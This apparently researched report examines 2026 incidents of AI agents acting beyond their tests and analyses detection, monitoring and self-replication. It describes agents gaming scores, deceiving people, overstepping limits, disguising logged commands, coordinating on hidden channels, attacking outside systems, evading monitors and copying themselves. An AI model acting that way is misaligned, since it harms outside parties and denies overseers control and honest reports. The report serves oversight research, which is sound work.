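On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team running the test began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious code. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had ended all the runs and isolated the machines.

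The response was quick, but the alert came up to three days after the first unwanted action. The alert also depended on luck, because the agent had used Tor to get around some of GitHub's restrictions. It might have gone unnoticed for longer if it had used only an ordinary connection. AISI acknowledges that it had only general security monitoring and nothing designed to watch the test as it ran.

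### The false tip in Philadelphia

Anthropic disclosed problems with its own tests twice in 2026. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported in July that several models, including Mythos 5, had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic's review covered more than 141,000 cybersecurity tests.

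The second disclosure, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, followed on 9 October. It describes Claude models that exploited flaws in outside servers and worked around restrictions to get data that a service charged for. It also covers the false tip. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for tips.

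The model wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of the instructions, which prohibited the model from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms.

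The model submitted the tip on 18 July. Anthropic found it in its test logs 72 days later, on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Anthropic told the police nine days after that, on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. The total delay was 81 days, somewhat longer than the two months described in news reports. The police called the delay unacceptable.

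The police had a record of the false tip from the first night, but the email announcing it went to a spam folder, and nobody passed it on to investigators. For ten weeks, neither organisation knew it had a copy of the tip.

### The delays compared

| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | AISI | Anthropic and the Philadelphia police |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents involved | About 1,200 on the message board, of which about 700 joined the attack | Agents in 10 of 122 runs | 1 |
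| What the organisation testing them logged | Reasoning and actions, but few exact times; the message board was also a record | Transcripts of the runs; network traffic | Test logs |
| What raised the alarm | At Hugging Face, automated sorting of security data; at OpenAI, unusual account activity | Data leaving through Tor | A discovery in the test logs |
| Detection delay | Hugging Face: about 2 days; OpenAI: 11.5 days | Up to 3 days | 72 days |
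| Time from detection to attribution | Hugging Face: about a week; OpenAI: a day or less | Minutes | None for Anthropic; the police learned of the tip and its source together, after 81 days |

The 11.5-day figure for OpenAI is the time from the renewed internet access on 8 July to the alert on 19 July. On a strict reading of "detection delay", OpenAI noticed the problem earlier, because its staff saw unwanted behaviour in late May, about two weeks after the first message. But OpenAI did not begin to shut the tests down until 68 days after that message, which is long enough for a self-replicating population to grow considerably.

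In the two larger incidents, side effects of the agents' activity led to their detection. Tor traffic revealed the agent with the fake identities, and odd account activity revealed the group that had attacked Hugging Face. The false tip had no such side effect and took by far the longest to find. Three incidents are too few to support a general rule about which agents are hardest to detect.

### What an identifier would have changed

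A verifiable identifier would have been most useful to Hugging Face, which on 13 July knew about the attack but not who was behind it. If the agents' requests had included an identifier signed by OpenAI, Hugging Face could have contacted OpenAI that day instead of finding out who was responsible a week later. Tracing the agents through AI vendors' logs might also have identified the source sooner, if OpenAI had searched its test systems as well as its customers' sessions.

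However, the identifier would probably not have reached Hugging Face. OpenAI had no reason to sign internet requests from agents that were not supposed to have internet access. The agents also used other people's logins and sent some of their traffic through a machine they had broken into, which belonged to a customer of the cloud company Modal. Traffic sent through that machine would probably have lost any identifier added at the edge of OpenAI's network.

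Hugging Face did have an accidental identifier, the name of OpenAI's package server, but it is unclear when its investigators found the name or understood what it meant. A public directory of such names might have helped, though companies have good security reasons not to publish internal server names.

Separate identifiers would have been easier to introduce inside OpenAI. Many tests deliberately shared one credential for the package server, so hundreds of instances could look like a single user in its records. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new tests after the July outage. But the server still let agents create folders without logging in, and they built the new message board that way. If the server had required a separate credential from each instance, responders could have counted the agents on the board and cut them off one by one.

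Even complete ancestor links, which record what started each agent, would not have shown that these agents were working together. OpenAI's testing system had started them, and they became a group only because they found the same server. The agent that set up the main board called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. It handed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a larger budget, which then coordinated hundreds of others. In a random sample of 30 agents, METR found nine that had received assignments originating with the newer agent.

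Any agent could post on the board under any name, and on 13 July one accidentally posted as another and triggered an unwanted action. An agent then introduced a signature scheme in which each participant published a key under its chosen name and signed its later messages. By the end of that day, at least 19 agents had published keys, and the board contained 429 signed messages. The signatures could prove that two messages came from the same agent, but not which instance it was or who had started it. At least one agent seems to have trusted a signature without checking it.

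An identifier could have shown the open-source maintainer that several apparently independent people were all the same AISI agent. But the agent had invented those people to mislead the maintainer, so AISI could not have relied on it to attach the identifier. AISI would have had to send all traffic through a gateway that signed each request and blocked everything it could not sign. Blocking the Tor traffic might then have helped more than the signatures.

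The Philadelphia tip is the simplest case. The model had permission to be online and used an ordinary web form, so Anthropic could have signed its requests. The police website could then have rejected the tip or marked it as coming from an agent. Without such an automatic check, the identifier would have gone to the spam folder with the tip.

### What a log of messages between agents would have changed

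OpenAI had a log of most of the messages because the message board was on OpenAI's own server. METR received a copy made on 20 July. The part of the server that held the board contained about 20 million files and folders, of which 1.2 million belonged to the agents' messages and the files they had sent each other. OpenAI also trains some agents to work together through an official tool, but a log of that tool would have contained none of these messages.

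Counting new folders could have revealed the board without anyone reading the messages. By around 02:00 on 9 July, three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, far more than one would expect from programs installing software. The agents got into Hugging Face's production systems about 50 hours later. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that overseers look for such dense communication between agents.

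Reading the messages would have been even more useful. On the morning of 10 July an agent posted working Hugging Face credentials on the board. If a monitor had detected them, OpenAI could have warned Hugging Face about the threat and its source about 19 hours before the break-in.

Knowing which channels to log is difficult. Some agents had been using a different part of the server for several hours before the main board existed. Overseers would have to monitor every service that more than one agent can write to, including some that nobody thinks of as a way to communicate.

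One of AISI's agents left public messages on GitHub, which no test organisation controls, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse accounts it had created. Later agents found the messages and followed them. AISI could have discovered this by comparing what one agent posted with what another read in its own transcripts. A log of messages between agents would have made no difference in Philadelphia, where the model acted alone.

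### What an automatic alert would have changed

Before the incident, OpenAI had software that monitored models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It covered many training runs and most of the coding agents that OpenAI's staff used, but not these tests. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that the company's current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That would have been at least nine days before the alert on 19 July.

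The estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitoring after studying the same kinds of behaviour. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it. The alert on 27 June led responders to the right test and server, but the test continued.

OpenAI's new rule for responders may therefore matter as much as the monitoring. After a severe alert, responders must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. If this rule had applied in June, the test would probably have stopped, because responders had already confirmed that the agents were misusing the server. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers an alert.

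At AISI, an agent's first fake account could have triggered an alert designed for the test, before the agent used Tor. AISI is now introducing monitoring that can flag or block these actions as they happen. Such monitoring could have cut the detection delay from as much as three days to minutes.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects when a model tries to escape a test or unexpectedly gets internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The model in Philadelphia had not escaped from anything, and its instructions did not rule out using forms, so this classifier would probably have missed the false tip. A broader alert would be needed to catch it.

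Anthropic could have caught this tip with an alert for forms that a model submitted to police forces, courts or emergency services. An alert for forms submitted to any real organisation would have raised far more false alarms, because the test consisted of performing tasks on random websites. Most of those alerts would probably have been harmless, and staff might have started to ignore them. Anthropic went further and turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring works.

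### Missing records and unread records

The three organisations had the relevant logs, but they lost time mostly because nobody read them or because the people who did failed to stop the agents.

| Record | What happened to it | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents' reasoning in July | Stored, but no monitor was reading it | The agents had 11.5 days before an alert |
| The message board | Staff saw it in May and June, but the leaders who handled the July outage were unaware of it | OpenAI resumed the tests |
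| Transcripts of AISI's tests | Stored, but not monitored as the tests ran | Up to three days' delay |
| The false tip | Both Anthropic and the police stored it unread | 72 days' delay |
| The identity of Hugging Face's attacker | Missing from what Hugging Face could identify | About a week's delay in attribution |
| Exact times of OpenAI agents' actions | Missing from the transcripts | METR had to estimate them |
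| A complete list of OpenAI's running models | Apparently missing | OpenAI found one more copy to shut down on 29 July |

More logging would therefore have done little to improve detection unless a person or program had also read the logs. Attribution was a different problem because Hugging Face lacked information that only OpenAI had.

The last row of the table concerns the model behind most of the attack. By 23 July OpenAI had reports that all work with that family of models had stopped. Six days later it found another version still running, with little traffic. An up-to-date inventory of models and the tests using them would have made it easier to confirm that everything had stopped.

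In at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, an agent had disguised commands so that the log showed one command while the computer ran another. The researchers found only small trials of this technique, which the agents had developed to fool the test's automatic scoring. They found no sign that the agents were trying to deceive human investigators, but the technique could be used for that too. A log is more reliable if the software that writes it runs outside any machine the agent can control.

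Even complete and accurate logs would have been too long for people to read, since many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. METR's researchers used an estimated $400,000 of computing in six days, mostly to run AI agents that searched the transcripts. These agents made errors that sometimes took a while to notice. Hugging Face also needed AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events within hours. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. It then switched to an open-weight model on its own computers.

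METR used GPT-5.6 Sol for its analysis, which had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. The researchers noticed that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They did not catch it lying but could not rule out that some of its summaries were deliberately misleading.

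## METR's review of agents inside four AI companies

Unlike the agents in the July incidents, many agents never reach anyone outside the organisation that started them. AI companies use their own models, including unreleased ones, to write software and run experiments on internal computers, and outsiders may have no way to notice if one of these agents misbehaves. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published on 19 May, two months before the incidents, is the first systematic study of such agents at several companies. It covers agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March.

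METR wanted to know whether these agents could start a rogue deployment, one that runs without human knowledge or permission. For example, an engineer might give a coding agent a long experiment to run. The agent uses up its computing allowance, so it starts a second copy of itself on other machines the engineer is allowed to use, and doesn't mention the copy when it reports back. The copy is a very small rogue deployment. The agents that attacked Hugging Face are a less clear case, because OpenAI had started them but did not know what they were doing.

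### METR's access and tests

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including its raw chain of thought, which is the text the model writes while working through a problem. Each also provided non-public information about what the model could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how quickly the company was making progress. METR wrote a private report for each company and agreed with the company on which non-public information could appear in the public report before writing it.

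METR assessed companies rather than individual models. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) argues that testing a model alone misses part of the risk, because the risk from an agent also depends on the company's security. It adds that the transparency laws in California, New York and the EU cover models only once companies sell them. This is not quite right for California, which also requires large developers to summarise any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use.

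According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the tests used four of METR's own benchmarks, two others and eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. In MirrorCode, a benchmark METR developed with the research organisation Epoch, an agent has to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without access to the original code.

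METR also drew on a separate project at Anthropic that an Anthropic employee had started. David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks inside the company with access to its internal systems. He acted as a hostile Claude and tried to evade the software that monitors Anthropic's agents. The other three companies did not host a similar exercise, so there is less evidence about their monitoring.

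The companies had no right to approve the public report, but they could redact or anonymise information about themselves. METR mentioned redactions only where it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions, and some supporting details were removed without a note. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, partly because its work depends on good relations with the companies.

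### Motive

METR divided its evidence into means, motive and opportunity. The evidence on motive is mostly about cheating. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to have finished it. According to 80,000 Hours, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at one programming task when METR made it hard enough.

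One case resembles the example of the engineer's experiment. Opus 4.6 was told to solve a problem using an older model, GPT-3.5, but the account it had to use had run out of credit. It noted that the scoring checked only the answers, searched online for a free AI model and used that instead. Companies usually limit how much computing an agent can use, so an agent may have a reason to look for more just to finish its task, even if it has no plan to take power.

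METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder. The incidents came from public documents, private reports by the companies and METR's own tests. Without knowing how many agent runs they were drawn from, readers can tell little about how often agents behave this way. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

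### Means

Agents did best on projects where they could easily check their progress, such as rewriting programs or finding security flaws. On these projects, they completed work that would take human experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating what an opponent would do.

According to 80,000 Hours, an agent starting a small rogue deployment would have to obtain roughly as much computing power as its user can access, set up machines to run agents on it, and hide this from a user who was not looking closely. METR judged that agents at all four companies could do this. Rein found that an agent at Anthropic might get enough computing power to run about one copy of an existing frontier model unnoticed.

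Keeping a larger deployment going for weeks requires many correct decisions in a row, and the agents had poor judgement. Rein wrote 16 effective and 16 ineffective strategies for getting past Anthropic's monitoring. When METR tested whether models could tell which were effective, Anthropic's best internal models scored close to chance. This is fairly strong evidence that the models lack expert judgement, but 32 strategies are too few to rule out some skill. A model that classified each strategy correctly 60% of the time would get 17 or fewer right in about a quarter of such tests.

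### Opportunity

METR found that the companies' monitoring systems had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but that they varied in quality and could be disabled or fooled. Rein managed this at Anthropic with modest effort, though he could plan in private. METR concluded that the monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they had also had access to his notes and brainstorming.

METR concluded that the most advanced models relied on written reasoning for hard tasks, so a monitor could read their plans. It based this partly on the models' design and on how they performed without written reasoning. It also relied on the companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. Anthropic later disclosed that it had accidentally trained on the chain of thought in a fraction of runs. Such training could teach a model to hide its actual reasoning.

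Rein thought that Anthropic's monitoring might well miss a misaligned model on any particular occasion, but that the model would have to take many actions to achieve anything significant. He estimated that Anthropic would catch it within a few days, or weeks at most. For example, if monitors caught each unwanted action with a probability of 2%, independently of the others, they would have about a 64% chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) of catching at least one of 50 actions, and about a 98% chance of catching at least one of 200.

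The estimate of days or weeks assumes that each action has an independent chance of raising an alert. If an agent works somewhere that no monitor covers, taking more actions there does not make an alert more likely. The estimate therefore depends on how much of the agents' activity the company monitors.

### What METR concluded

METR's conclusion applies only to agents in use at the four companies in February and March 2026, so it is narrower than some of the headlines about it.

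| Question | METR's answer |
|---|---|
| Could agents start a small rogue deployment? | Plausibly, yes |
| Could they hide a large one from an active investigation by the company? | No |
| Could they make one robust against a high-priority effort to shut it down? | No |

Both negative answers assume that the company investigates. An agent that could not survive an investigation may still run for a long time if nobody starts one, or if staff find signs of a problem and do not follow them up, as happened at OpenAI in June and July. METR's conclusion also leaves open how long a small deployment could last if nobody looked for it.

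A company that did investigate could compare what 80,000 Hours lists as available records: transcripts, histories of the commands that agents ran, cloud logs, billing records, network monitoring and credentials. A rogue agent would have to make all of them consistent. At Anthropic and OpenAI, two people must approve access to a model's weights, the files needed to run it. Without the weights, an agent would find it hard to move to hardware outside the company's control.

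### How much internal activity companies monitor

METR's executive summary does not give the number of agents at any of the four companies, the share of their activity that the company logs, or how long staff take to review an alert. An overseer would want these figures, preferably broken down by type of agent, because a company may monitor its coding agents closely but barely monitor its test agents. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

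Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports on a later exercise at OpenAI. Looking only at internal agents that ran on GPT-5.5 or a stronger model, METR estimated that about 75% to 94% of their traffic was eligible for monitoring. It also found several vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but METR has not evaluated this.

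The monitoring figures measure shares of traffic, so they don't give the number of unmonitored agents. If 100,000 instances each produced the same amount of traffic, between 6,000 and 25,000 would have been outside the monitoring. But a few busy agents may produce much of the traffic, so the actual number could be much higher or lower. Traffic that was "eligible" for monitoring was also not necessarily checked, and the figures don't show whether a person read the resulting alerts.

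Anthropic has described its arrangements in more detail but has not given a percentage. In February, it listed automatic offline monitoring of Claude Code, along with security monitoring and checks on proposed changes to its software. Offline monitoring is automated review after the agent has acted, so it can speed up detection but cannot block the first unwanted action. In August, Anthropic said it had extended this review to most other internal uses of agents based on its frontier models. It also admitted that it had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts from its evaluations, and only afterwards.

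According to the same announcement, Anthropic's use of autonomous agents had grown by early April to a scale that its traditional access controls and monitoring were not built for, which may partly explain why coverage had fallen behind. The company moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. It reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to sensitive systems, and it now requires internal services to verify each other's identity before they communicate. It is also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

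A company can be wrong about its own coverage. According to a blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that it had gone eleven months without noticing a gap in a classifier. The gap concerned chemical and biological risks, not rogue agents, but eleven months is a long time to miss a gap when the company was looking for such problems.

A company or an auditor can measure how well monitoring works by planting transcripts of known bad behaviour. If the monitors flag 150 of 200 planted transcripts, the catch rate for that kind of behaviour is 75%. AI companies monitor their models with their own models, and a misaligned model might not report another copy of itself. 80,000 Hours explains that this might still work, because a company can check whether the monitor flags planted examples. In May companies were not yet running such tests at scale, since most did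 not consider collusion between models a problem. The results would also depend on the choice of examples, since a real rogue agent might do something that nobody had thought to plant.

### Why outsiders find internal agents hard to track

When an agent books a hotel room, the hotel, the bank and the deployer each have part of the record. An AI company's internal agent may deal with no outside organisation. The same company develops the model, runs the agent and often owns the hardware. The agent edits the company's code and sends requests to the company's servers, so no third party needs to see its identifier. The company therefore controls all the registries and logs that an overseer would use to check it.

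Outsiders may not know that an unreleased model exists. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers one that it calls only "Model 2". In mid-July this model was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5, but no customer could have come across an agent based on it.

If the company rents hardware, the cloud provider at least has a record of how much the company uses, but that record would reveal very little about a small rogue deployment. If an AI company has 500,000 chips and a rogue agent uses 50 of them, that is 0.01% of the total, far less than the normal day-to-day variation.

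An auditor could select chips at random and ask the company who had authorised the work on each. The probability of finding the deployment depends heavily on its size:

| Chips used by the rogue deployment | Share of 500,000 | Chips the auditor must check for a 95% chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.01% | About 30,000 |
| 5,000 | 1% | About 300 |

These figures are invented, but they help show why a large deployment is much harder to hide. They hold only if the auditor can recognise unauthorised work. Agents often inherit the permissions of the employee who uses them, so a rogue copy may be recorded under the name of an engineer who is allowed to use the machine. The auditor would have to ask the engineer, who might not remember every job. Giving each agent a separate identity with an ancestor link would make this check much faster, as long as the software that starts the job adds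 the link and the agent cannot change it.

Government overseers currently depend on what companies tell them. After Anthropic disclosed its incidents in July, Rep. Casar's office sent the company a follow-up letter listing questions it had not fully answered. The office wanted to know, for example, which period, models and types of evaluation the company's review of 141,006 test runs had covered.

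The newsletter article *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* notes that no US federal framework requires independent assessment of AI companies' internal agents. The White House accord on outside auditors is voluntary. METR has recommended regular third-party assessments across the industry, and after the Hugging Face attack it called for independent investigations of such incidents. According to The Decoder, the investigations would establish which models were involved, what the conditions were and which safeguards were active.

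### A voluntary pilot, and what followed

The Frontier Risk Report is good evidence for what it covers because METR could test unreleased models and compare the results with information about how the companies used them, which a public benchmark could not have done. But the four companies took part voluntarily, and any of them could have left without METR announcing it, so outsiders can't tell whether a fifth company joined and withdrew. Companies with poor monitoring have the most reason to stay out, so the results may be better than the industry average.

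The assessment also covered a single month. METR called it a pilot and tentatively planned a similar one for late 2026, but had apparently not published a second Frontier Risk Report by early December. Its later work has covered one company at a time, on terms that vary considerably.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's own account. Anthropic had the right to veto the review, though it made no redactions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) involved much more access, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster. METR could share its main conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence it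 could and could not discuss, so readers can see where evidence is missing but cannot check it.

That assessment is about the speed of AI research, not rogue deployments, but it affects how far anyone should rely on the March results. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR estimated capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. If that rate held from mid-March to early December, those eight and a half months produced about as much progress as 17 months at the earlier pace.

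METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. Current agents can probably still start small ones, unless companies have closed the gaps that made this possible. It is much less safe to assume that agents still could not hide a large one. The companies have improved their monitoring since March, but no published assessment covering all four companies compares those improvements with the agents' new abilities. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure, which may make such a comparison more difficult next time.

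## Self-replicating agents and the time left to act

The agents that METR reviewed ran on hardware that AI companies own or rent, so the companies could switch off any agents they found. The copies of a self-replicating agent, however, may run on machines that belong to thousands of unrelated people. Researchers have produced self-replicating agents in laboratories, under favourable conditions. The time left to stop one outside a laboratory would depend on how fast it multiplied, how soon somebody noticed a copy and how long people then took to act.

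### What an agent needs in order to multiply

Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, who worked on the evaluations team that later became METR, coined the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" in 2023 for an agent's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and cope with new problems. They warned that once an agent can do all this, it may become much harder to limit what else it can do. METR has since called the danger "rogue replication".

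RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks that UK AISI published in 2025, divides self-replication into four steps. The agent has to obtain resources such as computing power, get hold of the model's weights, start a copy on new hardware and keep that copy running for a long time. The best models then were good at using compute providers' websites, but they struggled to set up copies and keep access to the hardware. UK AISI concluded that the models posed no credible threat yet but were improving quickly. For a large population to form, the copies would also have to be able to complete all four steps.

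Whether an agent can be shut down depends mostly on whether it has its model's weights. An agent that calls a commercial model over the internet can copy its own program but not the model, so each copy stops working when the vendor blocks its access. An agent built on an open-weight model can copy the model too. An agent built on a closed model would have to steal the weights first, which is difficult at companies where two people must approve access.

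Either a person or the agent itself could start the replication. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), a study by the AI safety group Palisade, considers both cases. It concedes that current systems may have no lasting motivation to copy themselves, but adds that developers are training models to be more autonomous and to pursue longer-term goals. If a criminal releases the first copy, investigators have someone to look for, but an arrest would not stop the copies already running.

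### Copying onto a machine the agent can already use

Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, tested 32 models at Fudan University in Shanghai. They gave each model a general-purpose agent program and told it to copy itself to another machine, without explaining how. An attempt counted as successful only if the copy ran separately, had the same functions as the original and responded to requests. Each model had ten attempts, and 11 of the 32 could copy themselves. The success rate rose from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters, which can run on a personal computer, to 70% for one with 123 billion.

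Ten attempts are too few to rule out that the other 21 models can replicate themselves. A model that succeeds one time in ten has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of failing ten times in a row. But the test left out most of what makes replication hard in practice. The target was a simulated machine on a laboratory server, with basic software already installed. The agent had access to it, so it did not have to break in, and it did not have to pay for anything or avoid an owner who wanted to remove it.

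Pan and colleagues also saw some agents copy themselves without being told to, after the agents came across signs of a planned shutdown during another task. The scenarios were constructed, so they show that the behaviour is possible but not how often it would occur in ordinary use.

### Breaking into the next machine

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another. Ordinary worms carry a fixed set of break-in methods, so people can stop them by fixing the flaws those methods exploit. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built a worm that used an open-weight model to work out a method for each target. Over 15 week-long runs on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, it gained administrator access to an average of 23.1 machines per run and started working copies of itself on 20.4.

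The worm correctly identified a machine's weakness in 82% of attempts but gained administrator access in only 44%, mostly because the model made mistakes in the code it wrote. The worm still spread because other copies kept retrying the same machines. It also exploited three flaws that became public after the model's training, using published descriptions of them.

Guan and colleagues gave the worm a program that structured the model's reasoning and memory. They also gave it special tools for installing copies, because the model kept making errors when it installed them without the tools. With the tools, it installed a working copy on 88% of the machines it had broken into. In the main experiment, the copies also shared a pool of graphics processors outside the test network, so they did not have to set up the model again on each machine. In a separate test, that setup succeeded in 22 of 32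 attempts.

Every machine in the network had at least one planted weakness, and none had antivirus software or an active firewall. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, made a similar complaint about the Palisade study, comparing its test environments to "soft jelly". He thought the results might look much less alarming in a company with even a medium level of monitoring. But Guan and colleagues deliberately gave their worm no way to hide, and an attacker would probably add one.

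The worm could change its own code, so the researchers could not rely on the activity logs it produced. Investigators of a real outbreak would have the same problem. The researchers checked each machine independently for signs of a running copy and counted only the copies that both the logs and this check confirmed.

### Small models on household devices

Powerful graphics processors are expensive, and their owners tend to watch them. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, an Anthropic study, examined whether agents could use cheap household devices instead. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, reports that they connected 15 Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each, and ran a 26-billion-parameter model across them. It produced 0.39 tokens a second, so a 1,000-token answer would take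 about 43 minutes.

The replication test used eight emulated Android devices behind a firewall. GLM-5.2, a larger model, reached all eight in four of five trials. The researchers had left a debugging connection on the devices open to anyone, so they describe the result as an upper limit. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026), a Reuters report, also notes that the simplified tests left out some security steps.

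A model with nine billion parameters got itself or another model's software running on eight of nine types of hardware, which suggests that unfamiliar devices are not much of an obstacle. The difficulty is getting one model to do everything, as models with up to 30 billion parameters could complete many of the steps but made mistakes when doing them in sequence. Zhou and Freeman had not built a complete small self-replicating agent, but they estimate that if small models keep improving at the historical rate, they will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, and that such agents may be possible soon afterwards.

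Saxton tried something more modest on a small computer that controls the lights at home. A model with one billion parameters generated about 13 tokens a second, faster than Saxton could read, and passed six of eight checks. It also tried to switch on a garage light that was not on its list of devices. The next larger version needed more memory than the computer had free. One evening's test on one device proves little about replication, but it illustrates how a model small enough to run comfortably on a cheap device may be too unreliable to spread.

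### Instructions that spread between agents

Malicious text can also replicate by spreading between agents. *AgentWorm* (2026) describes an instruction that takes over one agent and gets it to pass the instruction to others. In tests with five language models, the attack succeeded 63% of the time and spread through several agents in a row. Sandboxing the agents stopped it completely. The software already included sandboxing, but publicly listed configurations rarely had it switched on.

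An overseer who only counted agents would miss an attack that hijacks existing agents, because the number of agents stays the same. Identifiers would not help detect it either, since each hijacked agent keeps its genuine one. Afterwards, though, the overseer could use them to contact the owners of all the agents that had received the hijacking instruction.

Agents can also create self-copying software without copying themselves. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Find AI Agents Creating Malware to Attack Each Other* describes a test in which several agents, unaware of each other, had to translate the same system into different programming languages. Within four hours they had written self-replicating malware to stop interference from the others. Deleting the agents would not necessarily have removed the malware, so a response that covers only agents may be incomplete.

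### No confirmed population outside a laboratory

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have confirmed a self-replicating population of AI agents outside a laboratory. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July came close in some respects, since they worked together on other people's machines for days, but OpenAI's testing system had started them.

The lack of a confirmed case is only moderate evidence that there is none. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) say in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study by the American research organisation RAND, that open models make detection harder because people can use and modify them unobserved. The experiments are better evidence against a large population, because the agents in them still needed weak targets and human help, but this evidence weakens as models improve.

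### Traces and who can see them

A growing population would leave traces with many organisations, none of which would have the full picture.

| Trace | Who can see it | Why they might miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Rented computing power | Compute providers | Each account may be small, and running agents looks like running a chatbot |
| Payments | Banks, card companies and cryptocurrency exchanges | The amounts may be ordinary and the account holder a real person |
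| Model downloads | Sites that host open-weight models | Many people download the same files, and copies can pass them on directly |
| Network traffic | Companies on their own networks; internet providers for homes | Encryption hides the content, and small models need little data |
| Stolen accounts | The account's owner and the service | The owner may rarely check the account |
| Requests without identifiers | Websites and other services | Many legitimate agents have no identifier either |

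Network traffic is the best trace of a large model being copied. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports experts' view that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would look suspicious. Small models are much easier to miss. Saxton's model file was 768 megabytes, and a compressed model with nine billion parameters might take up five gigabytes, about as much data as two hours of high-definition video.

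The direction of the traffic may be more revealing than the amount. A TV box normally receives a lot of data and sends little, so one that sent several gigabytes to a stranger's TV box would stand out to anyone monitoring it. In the design by Guan and colleagues, devices too weak to run the model send their questions to infected machines with graphics processors, so a company might notice an office camera exchanging messages with a research server all night. Home internet providers could see similar patterns, but they would need a reason to look and legal permission to examine customers' traffic.

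Zhou and Freeman point out that an AI worm could either carry the model weights with it or download them again from a public site. Repeated downloads would give the site a chance to detect the worm. Thousands of requests for the same model from household internet addresses might only mean that the model was popular, but requests from devices that people do not normally use to run models would be harder to explain. If each copy passed the files to the next, the site would record only the first download.

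Payments and server rentals are useful traces because they may lead to a person. They are also the traces a self-replicating agent can most easily avoid, by taking over machines instead of renting them. The duties on compute providers discussed earlier would not apply in that case. If the agent rents servers through a stolen account, the owner may complain about the bill, and the service can then see what else the intruder did with the account. But the account itself leads only to its owner, who is a victim of the theft.

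Comparing the traces should work better than waiting for one to become conclusive. If a provider finds an unauthorised copy on a rented server, it could send other providers a fingerprint of the program's files, the payment details and the addresses the copy contacted, and they could search their own records for matches. Somani and colleagues recommend that governments improve information sharing and the tracking of computing resources. A contact list would be an inexpensive first step.

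### When a missing identifier means something

Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests from agents in a day, ten of them from self-replicating agents without identifiers. The larger the share of legitimate agents that have identifiers, the more suspicious the service should be of a request without one.

| Share of legitimate requests with an identifier | Legitimate requests without one | Chance that a request without one comes from a self-replicating agent |
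|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7,992 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 999 | 1% |
| 99% | 100 | 9% |
| 99.9% | 10 | 50% |

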